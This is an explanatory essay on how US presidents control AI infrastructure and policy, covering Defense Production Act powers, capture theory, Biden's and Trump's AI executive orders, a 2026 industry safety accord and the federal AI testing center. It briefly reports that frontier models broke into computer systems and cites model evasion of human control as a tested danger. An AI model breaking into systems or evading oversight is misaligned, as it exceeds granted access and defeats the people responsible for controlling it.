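# Presidential control over AI infrastructure and how institutions can resist capture

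## What presidents control in AI, and what capture means

Federal law gives the president of the United States some control over each part of AI infrastructure, meaning the chips, data centers, electricity and model access that advanced AI needs. This control matters most for frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, because they take the most chips and power to train. Congress wrote most of the relevant laws for other purposes, such as keeping military technology from adversaries or supplying an army, and it usually left the decisions to the president or to officials who answer to the president. The same law can therefore produce quite different AI policy under two presidents, and people who want AI safety rules to last have to plan for the chance that their opponents will one day run the agency that enforces them.

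### The president's powers

Six powers do most of the work:

- Export licensing lets the Commerce Department forbid companies to send listed technology abroad without a license, so an administration can choose which countries and buyers get advanced chips. In June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls on the AI company Anthropic. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*, the step effectively created a licensing regime for models that could extend to other labs.
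- Procurement lets agencies decide which AI systems the government buys and on what terms. The Pentagon can also exclude a company from contracts for specific national security systems, under a provision that the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* identifies as Title 10, Section 3252.
- Control of federal land and permits lets agencies lease government sites to data center builders, and speed up or hold back the approvals that builders and power plants need.
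- Emergency production powers, mostly in the Defense Production Act of 1950, let the president put government orders ahead of private ones and pay companies to expand supply.
- Appointments let the president choose the people who run departments and agencies, usually with the Senate's consent, and dismiss most of them at will.
- Direction of agencies lets the president tell those people how to use whatever discretion the law leaves them: what to test, which rules to write, whom to investigate first.

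The Defense Production Act (DPA) is the broadest of these powers, and lawyers disagree about its limits. The Congressional Research Service report *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the DPA's three working parts. Title I covers priority orders and the allocation of goods. Title III covers loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies. Title VII contains definitions and smaller powers, including voluntary agreements with industry.

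Title VII also lets the government collect information from companies, and President Biden used it in 2023 to make AI developers report on their training runs and safety tests. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, and Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, took him to mean Title I, a far more coercive tool. The government routinely uses Title I to have its orders for existing products filled first. It is much less clear whether the government can compel a company to supply a product it doesn't currently make, and Rozenshtein finds the text ambiguous enough that courts might rule either way. He adds that a threat to use the Act can work even if no court ever rules on it.

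Presidents of both parties have stretched the Act. The first Trump administration and the Biden administration both invoked it during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Biden later used Title III for clean energy technology. In his second term, Trump has used it for minerals and natural gas, and in October 2026 he announced up to $150 million for oil refineries (Department of Energy, *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery*, 2026). In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) describes the Act as having become a general-purpose tool for subsidizing favored industries.

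Congress can take such powers back, sometimes by letting them expire. The original Act also let the president requisition property and set prices and wages, but Congress let those powers expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. The rest lapsed for several months in 1990–91 and again in October and November 2025. A stopgap funding law that took effect in September extends them only to December 11, 2026, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's text for the law, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). In April 2026, the House Financial Services Committee voted 41–0 to approve a bill that would renew the powers for five years, confine Title I's priority powers to declared emergencies and disasters, and move most Title III decisions from the president to other officials.

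### Orders, rules and statutes

How long a president's policy lasts depends a good deal on its form. An executive order is a written instruction to federal agencies. An agency rule is a binding regulation that an agency issues under powers Congress gave it. A statute is a law passed by Congress.

| Form | Who can undo it | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | Any later president, alone; Congress, if the order rests on power it delegated; a court | At once, for a president |
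| Agency rule | The agency, after repeating the rulemaking procedure; Congress, by law; a court | Often a year or more, for an agency |
| Statute | Congress, by passing another law; a court that finds it unconstitutional | Often years, and often never |

The Federation of American Scientists' *What Can President Trump “Undo”?, & More from CRS*, written during the 2016–17 transition, likewise quotes congressional researchers as saying that a new president can revoke a predecessor's orders immediately but cannot single-handedly repeal or amend a statute. Agency rules are harder to undo than orders but easier to undo than statutes. On the first day, a new president can tell an agency to start withdrawing a rule, but the agency must then normally publish a proposal, take comments, explain the change and defend it in court.

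An executive order stays in force until someone revokes it. In 2008, a counselor to President George W. Bush said of one such order that future presidents would "have to repeal or live with" it. But an order can fail even while the president who issued it is still in office. Ben Wilhelm, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, cites President Obama's order to close the Guantánamo Bay prison, which remained open.

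Statutes are also vulnerable, because a president who cannot repeal a law can still appoint people who use it as little as possible or for purposes its sponsors never had in mind.

### Two kinds of capture

Most writing on capture concerns industry capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. In the classic account, the economist George Stigler (1971) treated regulation as a product with buyers and sellers. Companies want to use the government's power to coerce, which no private company has, to obtain subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or fix prices. They tend to win because each company has much at stake, whereas an ordinary voter loses so little from any one regulation that learning about it isn't worth the trouble. Companies can also repay politicians with campaign money and jobs. Stigler concluded that, as a rule, industries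 acquire their regulation and it operates mainly for their benefit.

Stigler's "as a rule" is too strong. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that industries fought much of the environmental and consumer regulation of the period and often lost, and that Congress deregulated airlines and trucking within a decade. Stigler's evidence was also thin. He found tighter limits on truck weight in states where railroads hauled freight over shorter distances, and so competed more with trucks, and he took this as a sign of railroad influence. But sparsely populated states have long hauls and empty roads, and might allow heavy trucks because they do less harm there. Sam Peltzman, Stigler's student and later colleague, called Stigler's 1971 account of the captured regulator "overstated but highly provocative", in an essay that the Conversable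 Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) excerpts. Even so, capture was an early worry about AI regulation. In *Controlling AI*, Marcus (2023) feared that governments would make rules that entrench the large AI companies while doing too little for everyone else.

Capture by opponents is a different failure, in which people who reject a regulator's original purpose gain control of it. Stigler's theory does little to explain this, partly because, as Carrigan and Coglianese note, he hardly distinguished between politicians and the officials who work under them.

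To see how the two differ, suppose Congress creates a Frontier Model Board to test every frontier model before release and block any that fail. The large developers supply most of its engineers and nearly all of its data. After some years, the Board adopts a test that takes forty specialists six months to pass. Only the three largest companies can afford this, and the Board's staff, many of whom hope to work for one of them, grade them leniently. In this example of industry capture, the Board still looks busy and its budget is probably growing.

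Suppose the same Board has a scrupulous staff, but a new president who campaigned against model testing appoints a chair who agrees. Without any change to the statute, the chair leaves testing jobs empty and approves models on the developers' word, or perhaps blocks a model from a company that has quarreled with the White House. No company had to court anyone for this to happen, although companies that dislike testing may well have backed the president's campaign.

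The power to fire the Board's chair lets a president remove one who has grown too close to the industry, but a president who rejects the Board's purpose can use the same power to bring the Board down. The obvious remedy for either danger therefore worsens the other. Anyone designing such a body has to decide which danger is worse, or find protections that don't depend on who can fire whom.

### Why legislators tie an agency's hands

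Legislators often choose insulation, meaning any feature that makes a government body harder for the sitting president to direct. One common form is removal protection, a law that lets the president dismiss an official only for stated causes such as neglect of duty. In their 1989 law review article *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy*, McCubbins, Noll and Weingast explained why politicians might give up control on purpose, starting from the fact that a law is a bargain among people who want different things.

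Their model uses two dimensions of policy, but one is enough to see the point. Let a number from 0 to 10 measure how strict AI testing is, and suppose that policy starts at 0. The House wants 8, the Senate 6 and the president 3, and each will accept any change that brings policy closer to its own number. They settle on 5 and create an agency to carry it out. The agency then tests at a strictness of 4. The House and Senate would like 5 back, but the president prefers 4 and vetoes the correction. (The model leaves out veto overrides.)

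Suppose instead that the agency moves policy all the way to 2. All three now want something stricter, but the president will accept nothing above 4, since anything higher is further from the president's preferred policy of 3 than 2 is. When policy stood at 0, the president would have accepted anything up to 6. The three can no longer agree on the original bargain because the agency has moved the starting point, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

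Because legislators can't rely on punishing an agency after the fact, McCubbins and colleagues argue, they use procedures to constrain it in advance. Some procedures slow the agency down. If it has to announce a proposal, hear objections and build a written record, the groups that backed the law have time to raise the alarm before policy moves. Other procedures tilt the agency toward particular groups, which McCubbins and colleagues call stacking the deck. One way to do this is through the burden of proof. A drug company must show that a drug is safe before selling it, whereas when they wrote, the government had to show that a chemical was dangerous in order to keep it off the market. Legislators writing a law on frontier models must also decide who bears the burden of proof, and that choice may matter more than any of the law's general language on safety.

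They add in a footnote that the president, unlike Congress, can respond to a wayward agency alone, by firing its head or issuing an executive order. This difference, which matters a great deal for AI, leads them to expect Congress to care more about structure and procedure than presidents do.

The evidence for this theory is mixed. Its main case is air pollution. On this account, court rulings pushed policy away from the bargain behind the 1970 clean air law, and Congress, unable to restore it, tightened the agency's procedures in 1977 to prevent further surprises. That fits the theory, but it is a single case chosen to illustrate it. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, by the political scientist Steven Balla, tested deck-stacking on Medicare's reform of doctors' fees. The agency was more responsive to the doctors who expected to lose money than to those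 Congress had meant to help. Procedures seem to give a voice to the losers as well as the intended winners.

The theory also helps to distinguish agency drift from a new majority changing course, which can look alike from outside. An agency drifts when it departs from its law while the law stays the same. A new majority changes course when voters elect different people who change the law or use discretion it already gave them. If the statute requires the Frontier Model Board to test every model ("shall") and the chair stops testing, the Board has drifted, whatever the president promised in the campaign. If Congress repeals the requirement, a new majority has changed course, and supporters of testing have lost fairly. The case is harder if the statute only permits testing ("may"). A chair who then tests nothing has arguably broken no law but has defeated the Board's purpose. I would still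 call that capture by opponents, but whoever wrote "may" is partly at fault.

### Built to fail

The word "may" in a law like that often comes from people who didn't want the agency. The political scientist Terry Moe argued in a 1989 chapter, "The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure", that an agency's opponents help design it. Supporters of a new agency rarely have the votes to create it alone, so they compromise, and opponents use the compromise to ask for a weaker body. Graduate students' notes on the chapter, in Wikisum's *Moe*, list what opponents ask for: appointments that allow political direction, many chances to appeal and delay, and a duty to justify decisions with "objective" assessments of their consequences.

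An agency's supporters also weaken it. They know they will lose power someday, so they protect the agency from future politicians with rigid mandates, detailed procedures and as few political appointees as possible. They would never choose this design if they only wanted the agency to work well. Presidents want a bureaucracy they can direct from the center, so they add another layer of control. Moe's example of this process is OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency. Labor unions burdened it with awkward devices to force it to act, and business groups obtained a fragmented structure that made acting harder.

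Moe probably sees too much sabotage in some of this. A right to appeal also protects a company from a regulator's mistakes, and a cost assessment can stop a bad rule. His three main cases are all agencies from around 1970, in fields where business and its critics were already well organized. But he observed that the choices made at an agency's founding usually last longer and matter more than later ones, and Congress has not yet made most of those choices for AI. Opponents who win a weak appointments clause at the start may not need to capture the agency later, because they can wait for a friendly president.

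This raises two questions about AI, which are whether the use of these powers changes with the officeholder and what might impede a new president who wants to change course. The Defense Production Act suggests that use can change in some ways and not in others, since Biden and Trump both used Title III but spent the money on different industries. A president who wants to change course might be impeded by the wording of a statute, a court, a separate source of funding or a state government. Another possible obstacle is lock-in, where an earlier president has made a policy so hard to reverse that a successor who dislikes it leaves it alone.

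## The AI orders of Biden and Trump, 2023 to 2026

Joe Biden issued a long executive order on AI in October 2023. Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025, then signed an order in June 2026 that revived part of it. Federal policy on frontier models changed direction twice in under two years, the second time without a change of president.

### What Biden's order required

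Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), gave agencies tasks on subjects from workers' rights to biological weapons. Its most direct demands on AI companies relied on the Defense Production Act. The Commerce Secretary had 90 days to start requiring reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The term covered large general-purpose models that could seriously endanger security or public health, for example by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, automating cyberattacks or evading human control.

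A company had to report its current and planned training runs and how it protected them from intruders. It also had to report who held the model's weights (the numbers that determine what a model produces) and how it protected them. It had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous behavior, and describe what it had done about any problems. Anyone with a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

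Until Commerce wrote a better definition, the reporting requirement depended on the amount of computation. It covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. It also covered any cluster with a theoretical maximum of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. Running at that maximum, a cluster of exactly that size would reach the 10²⁶ threshold in 10⁶ seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum, so they would take longer.

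Under these provisions, the government received information but could not block a model's release, even if the company reported alarming test results. The order also required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to publish guidance on red-teaming within 270 days. It required the Energy Department to build tests for nuclear, chemical and biological dangers, and the Commerce Department to propose rules making American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models.

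It is unclear how much AI development the reporting requirement ever covered. *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order*, an unsigned newsletter essay, asserts that no model crossed the threshold before the order was revoked, but offers no evidence. Even if that is right, the requirement also applied to planned training runs, so a company might have had to report well before it finished a model above the threshold.

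### The revocation and what outlived it

On January 20, 2025, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 through an order that rescinded a batch of Biden's directives. Three days later he issued a replacement, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", which effectively ended the safety testing requirements, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. No separate statute required the reports that Biden's order had mandated. But the general power to collect information remained in the Defense Production Act, so a later president could bring the reports back without a new law, provided Congress keeps renewing the Act.

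The parts of Biden's policy that survived were mostly voluntary or older than the order. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a guide for organizations that build or use AI, predated 14110 and didn't depend on it. NIST had also made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to receive their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements left out some frontier companies and did not make the results public. The AI Safety Institute, the testing body, continued as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

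In May 2026, more than a year after the revocation, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI made testing agreements with the Commerce Department, as Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reported. They signed while the White House was considering a review process of its own, and that pressure explains the agreements at least as well as an industry habit left from the Biden years. *Persistent unilateral action*, a paper built on a formal model, argues that a president's action can last by strengthening a weak interest group until opposition to its demands softens. This does not easily explain the agreements with Google and Microsoft, which are hardly weak.

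### How long executive orders last

Order 14110 was in force for one year and 82 days. The political scientist Sharece Thrower's work is the best starting point for judging whether that is unusual. *To Revoke or Not Revoke* (Thrower 2017) exam ​ines the revocation of executive orders between 1937 and 2013 using survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use to study how long patients live. An order enters the data when a president issues it and leaves when a president revokes it. Orders still in force at the end of that period count as having survived so far.

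Her model, known as a Cox model, can be written as

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Here h(t) is the risk that a president revokes an order at age t, given that it has lasted until then, and h₀(t) is the baseline risk at that age. Each x describes the order or its political context, such as whether the sitting president and the one who issued it belong to different parties. Each b measures how strongly that factor affects the risk. If b were 0.3 for a difference in party, the risk would be about 35 percent higher when the parties differ, since exp(0.3) is about 1.35.

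Thrower found that presidents tend to revoke the executive orders of predecessors they disagree with. She also found that orders last longer if they cite a recent statute, concern foreign policy or were issued during conflict between the president and Congress. In a later essay, *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy*, she attributed the durability of orders issued during such conflict to their higher quality and the wider agreement behind them.

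*Between Two Fires*, a later manuscript that builds on her article, covers 2,951 non-ceremonial orders from 1955 to 2013. Presidents eventually revoked 32.9 percent of them and substantively amended 11.2 percent. In an average year, an order had a 1.1 percent chance of revocation. The odds of revocation were 86 percent lower when the sitting president faced a Congress controlled by the other party, and 83 percent lower when public disapproval of the president was 46 percent rather than 28 percent.

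The estimates about Congress are fragile. Lowande and Poznansky repeated Thrower's analysis in *Executive Action that Lasts* and found 65 orders whose revocation had been attributed to the wrong president. They could also make the main effects positive, negative or insignificant by changing which other variables they included. About 23 percent of all the revocations in the original data came from a single 1986 order, in which President Reagan revoked more than 360 mostly obsolete orders. The effect of disagreement between presidents held up best.

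Their own model estimates the odds that each of 6,373 orders was revoked during the next presidential term. For an easily reversible order, a successor from the other party multiplies those odds by about 2.3 (with uncertainty from roughly 1.3 to 4.1) when the president's party controls Congress both before and after the handover. Orders that do something harder to reverse, such as setting aside public land, had about 60 percent lower odds of revocation, other things being equal.

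Biden issued Executive Order 14110 while Republicans held the House, which on Thrower's account should have helped it last. Nearly everything else counted against it, since his successor came from the other party and had a Congress controlled by his own party, and the order consisted largely of reports and guidance that produced nothing physical. Its early revocation broadly fits these studies, though one order can't test them.

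Counting formal revocations also misses a lot. In 2026, ideas from a revoked order returned in a new one, and the president reversed course without revoking anything.

### From deregulation to alarm

Through 2025, the Trump administration treated worry about AI safety as a mistake or a sales tactic. In February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. In October, David Sacks, then the White House's AI and crypto czar, accused the AI company Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", according to the law firm Jones Walker. In December, Trump signed an order aimed at state AI laws.

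Then Anthropic built Mythos, a model that could find software flaws with extraordinary speed and precision. Anthropic withheld it from the public and gave access to roughly 50 companies. The administration had promised to stay out of the industry's way, but it blocked Anthropic's proposal to raise the number to 120 on April 30, 2026, according to Jones Walker. Platformer reports that the White House objected on security grounds and also doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power left to serve the government, which Anthropic denied.

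OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched Mythos, and the White House began to consider an order that would give the government a formal role in vetting new models. Officials publicly disagreed about what that role would be. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said future AIs might go through a process "just like an FDA drug", meaning a regulator would have to approve them before sale. Sacks and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, played this down, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting*. Hassett later said that nobody wanted a giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs. Officials also fought over whether the Commerce Department or the national security agencies should do the testing.

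### The order Trump shelved in May

*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that on May 20 the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony for an AI order the following afternoon. Trump called off the ceremony hours beforehand. He told reporters that he disliked parts of the order and didn't want to endanger America's lead over China.

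What changed his mind is less certain. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, describes an overnight pressure campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks, who by then had left the czar's job. Sacks reportedly called the draft "just something doomers wanted". The lobbying firm BGR mentions only Sacks, and also with a "reportedly". The cancellation, Trump's stated reason and the text of the draft, which Politico published on May 22, are all well established. The evidence for the calls comes from press reports, and even if all three men did phone, nobody outside the White House can say which call mattered. The industry was also divided, since OpenAI supported the order, according to *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order*.

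### The order Trump signed in June

Twelve days later, on June 2, Trump privately signed order 14409. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, calls its text nearly identical to the leaked draft. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) identifies two notable differences: the signed version lets the government examine a model for up to 30 days instead of the draft's 90, and it names the Commerce Secretary among the officials to consult. Some in the industry had wanted a limit of 14 days. Sean Cooksey, a BGR director and Vance's former counsel, concluded that Sacks had won on timing but lost the larger dispute.

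The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) required several agencies to set up a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities within 60 days. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government early access to those models and work with it to choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who also get early access.

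| | Biden's order 14110 (2023) | Trump's order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What companies do | Must report | May take part |
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations in training, until Commerce set another definition | Those with advanced cyber abilities, judged by a classified test |
| Who draws the line | Commerce Secretary | Director of the NSA |
| What the government gets | Reports, including test results | Access to the model for up to 30 days |
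| Main dangers in view | Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, evasion of human control | Cyberattacks |

Trump's order goes further than Biden's in one respect, because a government that has the model can run its own tests instead of relying on the company's report. It is weaker in most other ways. Developers can decline to take part, and the Congressional Research Service warns that this, a narrow definition of covered models, or too short a review could leave gaps. The order also provides no new money.

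The 30 days run before release to the other trusted partners, as Just Security points out, though press accounts often described them as a review before public release. The partners may then have privileged access for an indefinite period. If companies go along with the scheme, it could give the government a lasting say in who gets the best models first.

The order disclaims any mandatory licensing. Senator Bernie Sanders said it did almost nothing to protect Americans, while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected to what he called the "fiction of 'voluntarism'". The Commerce Department's export controls on Anthropic that same month gave Thierer's worry some support, because a company that knows the government can impose such controls may not feel free to refuse a request for early access.

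By October, the government had reviewed top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to unnamed sources in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026). The order gave the NSA the power to designate models, but Curi reports that the Commerce Department manages the reviews.

### The September accord and the task force

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's AI business, now part of SpaceX. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the two-page text, each company should set up four layers of control:

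- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and use, and keep it from breaking into computer systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator who checks them independently
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed

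The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves.

It had no dates either until December 3, when the companies met administration officials and agreed on some. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies only "aim to" have their board committees meet by the end of January, according to the statement quoted in the Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing any work, so a company could meet all of its deadlines before an outsider had examined any of its models.

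The officials at that meeting belonged to the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced on October 4. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Emil Michael of the Pentagon; Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; and Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in 2025. Curi reports that the group has 120 days for its work, which would end around the start of February if counted from the announcement.

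The administration is still split into two camps. Curi places Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among those encouraging some oversight, and Sacks and Michael among those wary of anything that might slow the companies down. Kupor argues that detailed legislation would soon be obsolete. He and other officials expect securities law to give audits and board reports force. This is plausible if a company misleads its investors about safety, but under the accord the auditors report to the board, and investors may never learn what the auditors found.

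### Officeholder or events

The simplest explanation for these changes is that policy follows the president and the president's advisers. The best evidence is the revocation of Biden's order on January 20, 2025, when the president had changed but AI was no less dangerous. The contents of the orders also changed with the president. Biden's made reporting compulsory and included civil rights and labor, whereas Trump's is voluntary and deals mainly with cybersecurity. In May 2026, people with access to Trump seem to have been able to delay an order overnight, and its review period was two-thirds shorter when it came back.

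This explanation does not account well for the spring of 2026, when the same president and vice president accepted an idea their own officials had mocked. The timing and content of Order 14409 suggest that Mythos changed their minds, since the order concentrates on the ability that made Mythos alarming. The accord fits the same pattern, because its language about models breaking into other systems followed disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had done this.

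Sacks moved from the czar's job to an advisory council around the time Mythos appeared, which complicates the comparison because the adviser and AI's capabilities changed together. His departure may have given Wiles and Bessent more room to act. But Sacks could apparently still help stop a signing ceremony, and the order came back almost unchanged within two weeks, which suggests that the pressure for it didn't depend on his absence. Public anger about data centers was also growing, and Platformer notes that it was putting the administration at odds with its own voters.

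The timing of Trump's actions seems to have depended on events, while the people in office chose the response and how much evidence they needed first. Biden's 2023 order named automated cyberattacks as a danger when they were still largely a forecast, whereas Trump waited until a model could carry them out. Waiting worked tolerably well with Mythos because Anthropic recognized what the model could do and held it back. It would be a much worse policy for a danger first discovered through an attack.

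A successor could easily abandon either of Trump's 2026 measures. The next president could revoke 14409 as easily as Trump revoked 14110. The accord wouldn't need revoking, because an uninterested White House could stop asking the companies whether they had kept their promises.

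## The federal AI testing center

Congress has never passed a law establishing the body that tests frontier AI models for the US government. The Commerce Department created it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at President Biden's direction, and placed it inside NIST, the department's measurement and standards agency. Trump's appointees renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. Without a law protecting it, a Commerce Secretary could have closed it with a memo at any point, but Trump's appointees kept it even though they partly distrusted it.

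### An institute without a statute

Biden's October 2023 order gave NIST much of the work that the AI Safety Institute took on, but it didn't mention an institute. Elizabeth Kelly, one of Biden's economic advisers, became the institute's director in February 2024. More than 200 companies, universities and nonprofits joined a consortium to work with the institute, and Congress set aside up to $10 million for the institute in March. By the end of the year, the institute and its British counterpart had tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI and published the results. The US institute had no power to require companies to submit models or delay releases.

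The institute had a legal basis, though some critics in 2024 called it unlawful because Congress had not created it. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 had directed NIST to work on AI standards and allowed it to support research on measuring AI systems, and department heads routinely set up offices to do work that a statute assigns to them. The $10 million also suggests that Congress knew about the institute and was willing to pay for it. The critics had a stronger case about accountability, because no statute defined the institute's mission, required it to publish anything or gave the Senate a vote on its director. A new administration that disliked the institute could take advantage of these gaps.

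### The charge that insiders had captured it

Other critics said that the wrong people controlled the institute, and some saw industry capture. Large AI companies belonged to the consortium, and the institute could test only what a company chose to hand over. In October 2024 more than 60 companies and other organizations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, asked Congress to make the institute permanent. By Stigler's account, an industry that asks for its own regulator expects to profit from it. But the institute could not keep competitors out of the market or hand out subsidies, so it had little to offer a company seeking protection. The companies may have preferred one federal tester to a different set of tests in each state.

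The more unusual charge was about researchers who think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. In April 2024 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Paul Christiano the institute's head of AI safety. At OpenAI, Christiano had helped develop the technique of training models on people's ratings of their answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, which tested GPT-4 before its release. In 2023 he had said on a podcast that the chance of "doom" might be around 50 percent soon after AI reached human level.

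A month before the announcement, the news site VentureBeat reported, citing unnamed sources, that some NIST employees were threatening to resign over Christiano's expected appointment. They reportedly feared for the agency's objectivity because of his links to effective altruism, a movement whose donors fund much of the research on AI catastrophe. No wave of resignations became public. In December 2023, members of the House Science Committee from both parties had already questioned how NIST would choose the outside groups that received the institute's research money, and complained that AI safety research was often self-referential.

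This charge deserves a serious answer, because people with a shared belief can capture an agency just as people with a shared financial interest can. The people who choose the tests decide which dangers officials hear about. If they all expect AI to escape human control, they might spend a small budget testing for that and neglect fraud or discrimination.

However, in 2024 few people outside the AI companies and the groups worried about catastrophe knew how to test a model for dangerous abilities. Trump's Commerce Department seems to have faced the same shortage in 2026, when its first choice for director was Collin Burns, who had done safety research at OpenAI and Anthropic. The institute's early tests also don't seem to reflect only one faction's concerns, since they covered biology, hacking, software engineering and how well a model's safeguards held up, and the Trump administration has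 kept testing for much the same things.

### How leaders disable an agency

Two law review articles written after Trump's first term describe what leaders can do to an agency they don't want. David Noll's *Administrative Sabotage* (2022) defines sabotage as an agency's deliberate attempt to kill or nullify a program it administers. Noll argues that agencies do this because presidents ask them to, and that presidents ask because getting Congress to repeal a program is difficult and politically damaging. An agency that shirks or drifts may recover under its next head, but Noll thinks sabotage does more lasting damage.

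*Structural Deregulation* (2021), by Jody Freeman and Sharon Jacobs, focuses on an agency's capacity to do its work. A president can weaken that capacity by leaving the agency short of staff and without a permanent head, sidelining its experts, shifting its resources elsewhere, filling its time with busywork or damaging its reputation. Leaving a job empty is harder to challenge in court than repealing a rule. Moving an office can remove staff as effectively as firing them. When the first Trump administration moved the headquarters of the Bureau of Land Management from Washington to Colorado and other western states, only 41 of the 328 affected employees relocated, according to figures the Interior Department released in 2021.

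Both articles are about agencies with duties assigned by Congress, which can give an agency's defenders grounds to sue. In 1973 President Nixon put Howard Phillips in charge of the Office of Economic Opportunity, an antipoverty agency, to dismantle it. A federal judge stopped him, ruling that he could not shut down programs that Congress had authorized and funded. The AI Safety Institute's supporters would have struggled to bring a similar case. In Noll's strict sense, nobody could sabotage the institute, because it had no statutory program to nullify. But its new leaders could use every method on these lists, and they faced fewer obstacles than Phillips did.

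### A changed mission

The institute survived its first months under Trump, though they looked like the start of a closure. Kelly left in February 2025. Later that month, Axios reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 probationary employees, who are recent hires with weak job protection. Because the institute was barely a year old, the cuts would have removed a large part of its staff. NIST eventually dismissed far fewer people.

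In March 2025, before the center was renamed, Wired reported that NIST had sent members of the center's consortium a revised research agreement. The agreement no longer mentioned "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness", and it gave priority to reducing "ideological bias" and to economic competitiveness.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the new name in June. He said people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). This wording is odd because the institute had never issued a binding standard. But Lutnick also said that CAISI would evaluate commercial AI systems and make sure they stayed secure to national security standards, which is close to what the institute had been doing.

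People expected the center to turn from safety to acceleration, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), but it kept testing models. In September 2025 it published an evaluation that found serious security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It also tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* rated it the most capable Chinese model at its release, though still behind the leading American ones. The center's mission arguably narrowed, as fairness largely dropped out and competition with China moved toward the front, but it continued to test for dangerous abilities.

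The center also signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. The Commerce Department said at the time that it had renegotiated the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect Lutnick's directives and Trump's AI action plan, Axios reported. A leader who wanted to deprive the center of work probably would not have sought more models for it to test.

### Three heads in 2026

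The center's recent history comes closest to Freeman and Jacobs's description in its vacancies. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Burns as director and dropped him within days. Axios cites reports that officials pushed him out after four days on the job, but Mitchell's sources said the department picked someone else while Burns was still going through the hiring process.

The reason is also uncertain. A Commerce official told Mitchell only that the department had decided to go in a different direction. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House had Burns removed after realizing that he used to work for Anthropic. The Post's account is plausible, because Anthropic was then in open conflict with the Pentagon. There is a reasonable argument for keeping a company's recent employee out of the office that tests its models,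 but Burns's past employers were no secret, and the department could have weighed that objection before it chose him.

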